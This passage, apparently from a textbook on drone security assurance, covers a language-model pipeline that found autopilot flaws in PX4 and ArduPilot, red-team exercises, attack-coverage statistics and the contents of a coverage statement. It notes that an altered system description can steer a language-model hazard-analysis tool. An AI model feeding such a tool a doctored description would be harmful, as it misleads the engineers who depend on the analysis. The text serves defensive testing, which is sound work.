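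*Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used language models to propose a separate rule for each suspected flaw. Static analysis first traced how each operator command affects the rest of PX4 or ArduPilot. One language-model agent then read the traced code and proposed flaws, a second wrote and ran a simulation test for each, and a third checked the flight log for the predicted behaviour.

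| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws proposed | 428 |
| Testable in simulation | 193 |
| Reported after analysis of the logs | 147 |
| Confirmed by two experts | 107 |
| Left after merging duplicates | 105 |

Of the 105 flaws, 57 concerned badly handled command inputs, 29 inconsistent values inside the software, 11 departures from the MAVLink specification, and 8 safeguards that the software did not enforce.

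Several of them show how the blocking claim can fail while every protected value is correct. If an operator uploaded a new no-fly zone across the path of a mission already in memory, PX4 accepted the zone but did not reliably recheck the mission, so the drone could fly into the zone. On the delivery drone, both the boundary and the mission record would have integrity, and a signature on either would verify. In another case, a pause command changed the displayed mode to "hold", but the navigation code kept flying the vehicle towards the next waypoint. ArduPilot also accepted one stored location for setting down a payload but later treated it as missing, and began to set the payload down wherever the vehicle was.

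The 105 flaws are only some of those in the two autopilots. The study left out more than half of the suspected flaws because testing them required real hardware, including winches, the delivery drone's most dangerous component. The log analysis also recognised only 19 of 25 flaws (76%) in a separate test on 50 logs. If it missed the same proportion in the main study, about 141 of the 193 were real flaws (107/0.76), including about 34 of the 46 it rejected. This is a rough estimate from a small sample. The experts would not have caught such errors because they reviewed only the reported flaws. The study did not cover low-level controllers, sensor drivers or false satellite signals.

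### Attacking the protection itself

Most of these tests are designed to find mistakes. To test the strength claim, the defender has to authorise a group, called a red team, to try to defeat the protection and change tactics when an attempt fails. Its results are most informative if its members know how the protection works, because a real attacker may learn this from a stolen drone or a former employee.

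In 2015, DARPA, the US military's research agency, let a red team try to disrupt Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing helicopter with specially verified software. The team had six weeks and started with access to part of the helicopter's computer system, but could not break into the rest. This is good evidence that the isolation between software components was strong. It is much weaker evidence that the helicopter could withstand false sensor readings, which an attacker can cause without breaking through that isolation.

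The outcome was different at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest with cash prizes, in March 2023. A team from the French security company Synacktiv broke into a Tesla's gateway computer, which controls traffic between the car's internal networks. One success like this disproves a claim that a protection always works. A failed attempt is harder to interpret because it depends on the attackers' skill, time and access, so the defender should record all three with the result.

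### Why averages mislead

A single percentage can hide the route that matters most. Suppose each of the drone's protections stops 90% of the attacks it faces, independently of the others. If *e*ᵥ is the probability that protection *v* stops an attack, an attack on route *r* succeeds with probability

*f*(*r*) = ∏ (1 − *e*ᵥ),

where the product covers the protections in the chosen set that apply to *r*. With A, P and C, each route has one effective protection, apart from any overlap the defender has not counted. Adding M gives routes 2 to 5 a second one:

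| | A, P and C | A, P, C and M |
|---|---|---|
| Routes 1, 6 and 7 | 10% | 10% |
| Routes 2 to 5 | 10% | 1% |
| Average of the seven routes | 10% | 4.9% |
| Attacker's best route | 10% | 10% |

The average falls by half because (3 × 10% + 4 × 1%) / 7 ≈ 4.9%. It would suit accidental faults that affect each route equally often. But an attacker who knows the drone will choose route 1, 6 or 7 and have the same chance as before. To reduce the attacker's best chance, the defender has to strengthen every route that shares the highest figure. M is still worth having if routes 2 to 5 are the easiest to reach, but the average does not show that.

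The 1% figure is also optimistic, because it assumes that A and M fail independently, and they may fail together. If half of each protection's 10% failure rate came from one shared cause, such as a replaced public key, both would fail in about 5.3% of attacks, more than five times as often.

A claim that a defense stops 90% of attacks often means that nine out of ten test attacks always fail and one always works. An attacker who finds the one that works can use it on every drone of the same design, with a success rate close to 100%. If each attempt instead had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

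### What 300 trials without a failure show

Suppose the drone's protections stop all of 300 test attacks. The true failure rate *p* may still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, and this falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

The defender can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit. Avis found all five reinserted bugs, but by the exact formula, at the same confidence level, it could still miss up to 45% of such bugs.

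The bound applies to the mix of attacks in the trials. If the team divides 300 trials equally among seven routes, each route gets about 43, and the bound for any one route loosens to about 7%. A bound of 1% for each route takes 300 trials per route, or 2,100 in total. Hundreds of nearly identical trials also provide less information than the same number of independent trials.

The faults used in a trial can also differ from those an attacker would choose. In the DriveFI study, 5,000 random faults caused no hazards in two driving systems, which suggests a hazard rate below 0.06% for that kind of fault. When the team deliberately chose which faults to inject and when, 460 of 561 caused a hazard. The random faults were probably milder than the selected ones, and an attacker would not choose mild faults.

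Reusing the same trials after repairs can make coverage look better than it is. If 3 of 300 trials fail and the team fixes those three flaws, a rerun in which all 300 pass does not establish the 1% bound, because the team has adapted the software to those trials. The team needs new trials, preferably designed by people who have not seen the old ones.

### What a coverage statement must contain

A reader can judge a coverage figure only with the conditions behind it. For the delivery drone, a short statement could contain:

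| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Harms | Lowering a parcel onto a person, hitting an obstacle, delivering without the operator's permission |
| Attacker's access | Radio range, the camera's view, mission uploads and flaws in the navigation software; not the signing key or the inside of the drone |
| Route list and date | Seven routes, October 2026, with the catalogues searched and the people and tools that compiled the list |
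| Assumptions | The stored public key is genuine, the clock is correct, and the two cameras do not share a height estimate |
| Residual routes | Jamming, theft, a malicious operator, and position errors too gradual for the sensors to reveal |
| Response after an alarm | Stop the winch, then hover, return home or land, with a time limit for each |
| Review triggers | A change to the software, sensors, winch or keys; a new relevant attack; an unexplained alarm; 12 months without a review |

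The statement should give the result for each route, including the weakest, with the number and kind of trials behind it. An operator learns much more from "P stopped 300 of 300 simulated satellite attacks of four kinds" than from "100% coverage".

If a language model helped write the list, the record should include the model's version, the description of the drone it received and its complete output. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which applies STPA to a hazard-analysis tool of this sort, identifies calls to the model that nobody logged, results attributed to the wrong version, and an altered system description that steers the analysis. Without these records, nobody can repeat the work or tell whether an omission came from the model or from its input.

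The response to an alarm needs its own tests, because detecting an attack does not prevent harm if the drone then does the wrong thing. In the PX4 pause flaw, the display showed "hold" while the aircraft kept flying. A test of the delivery drone should therefore check whether the winch and the aircraft actually stop, and measure how long they take.

Each trigger should come with a list of the parts of the statement to recheck. For example, a new winch controller with a test mode could bypass the authorisation, so the defender would have to recheck routes 1 to 3 and look for new ones. If the camera were replaced, the defender would have to repeat the trials for route 7. Until these checks are done, the coverage figure applies only to the drone as it was before the change.
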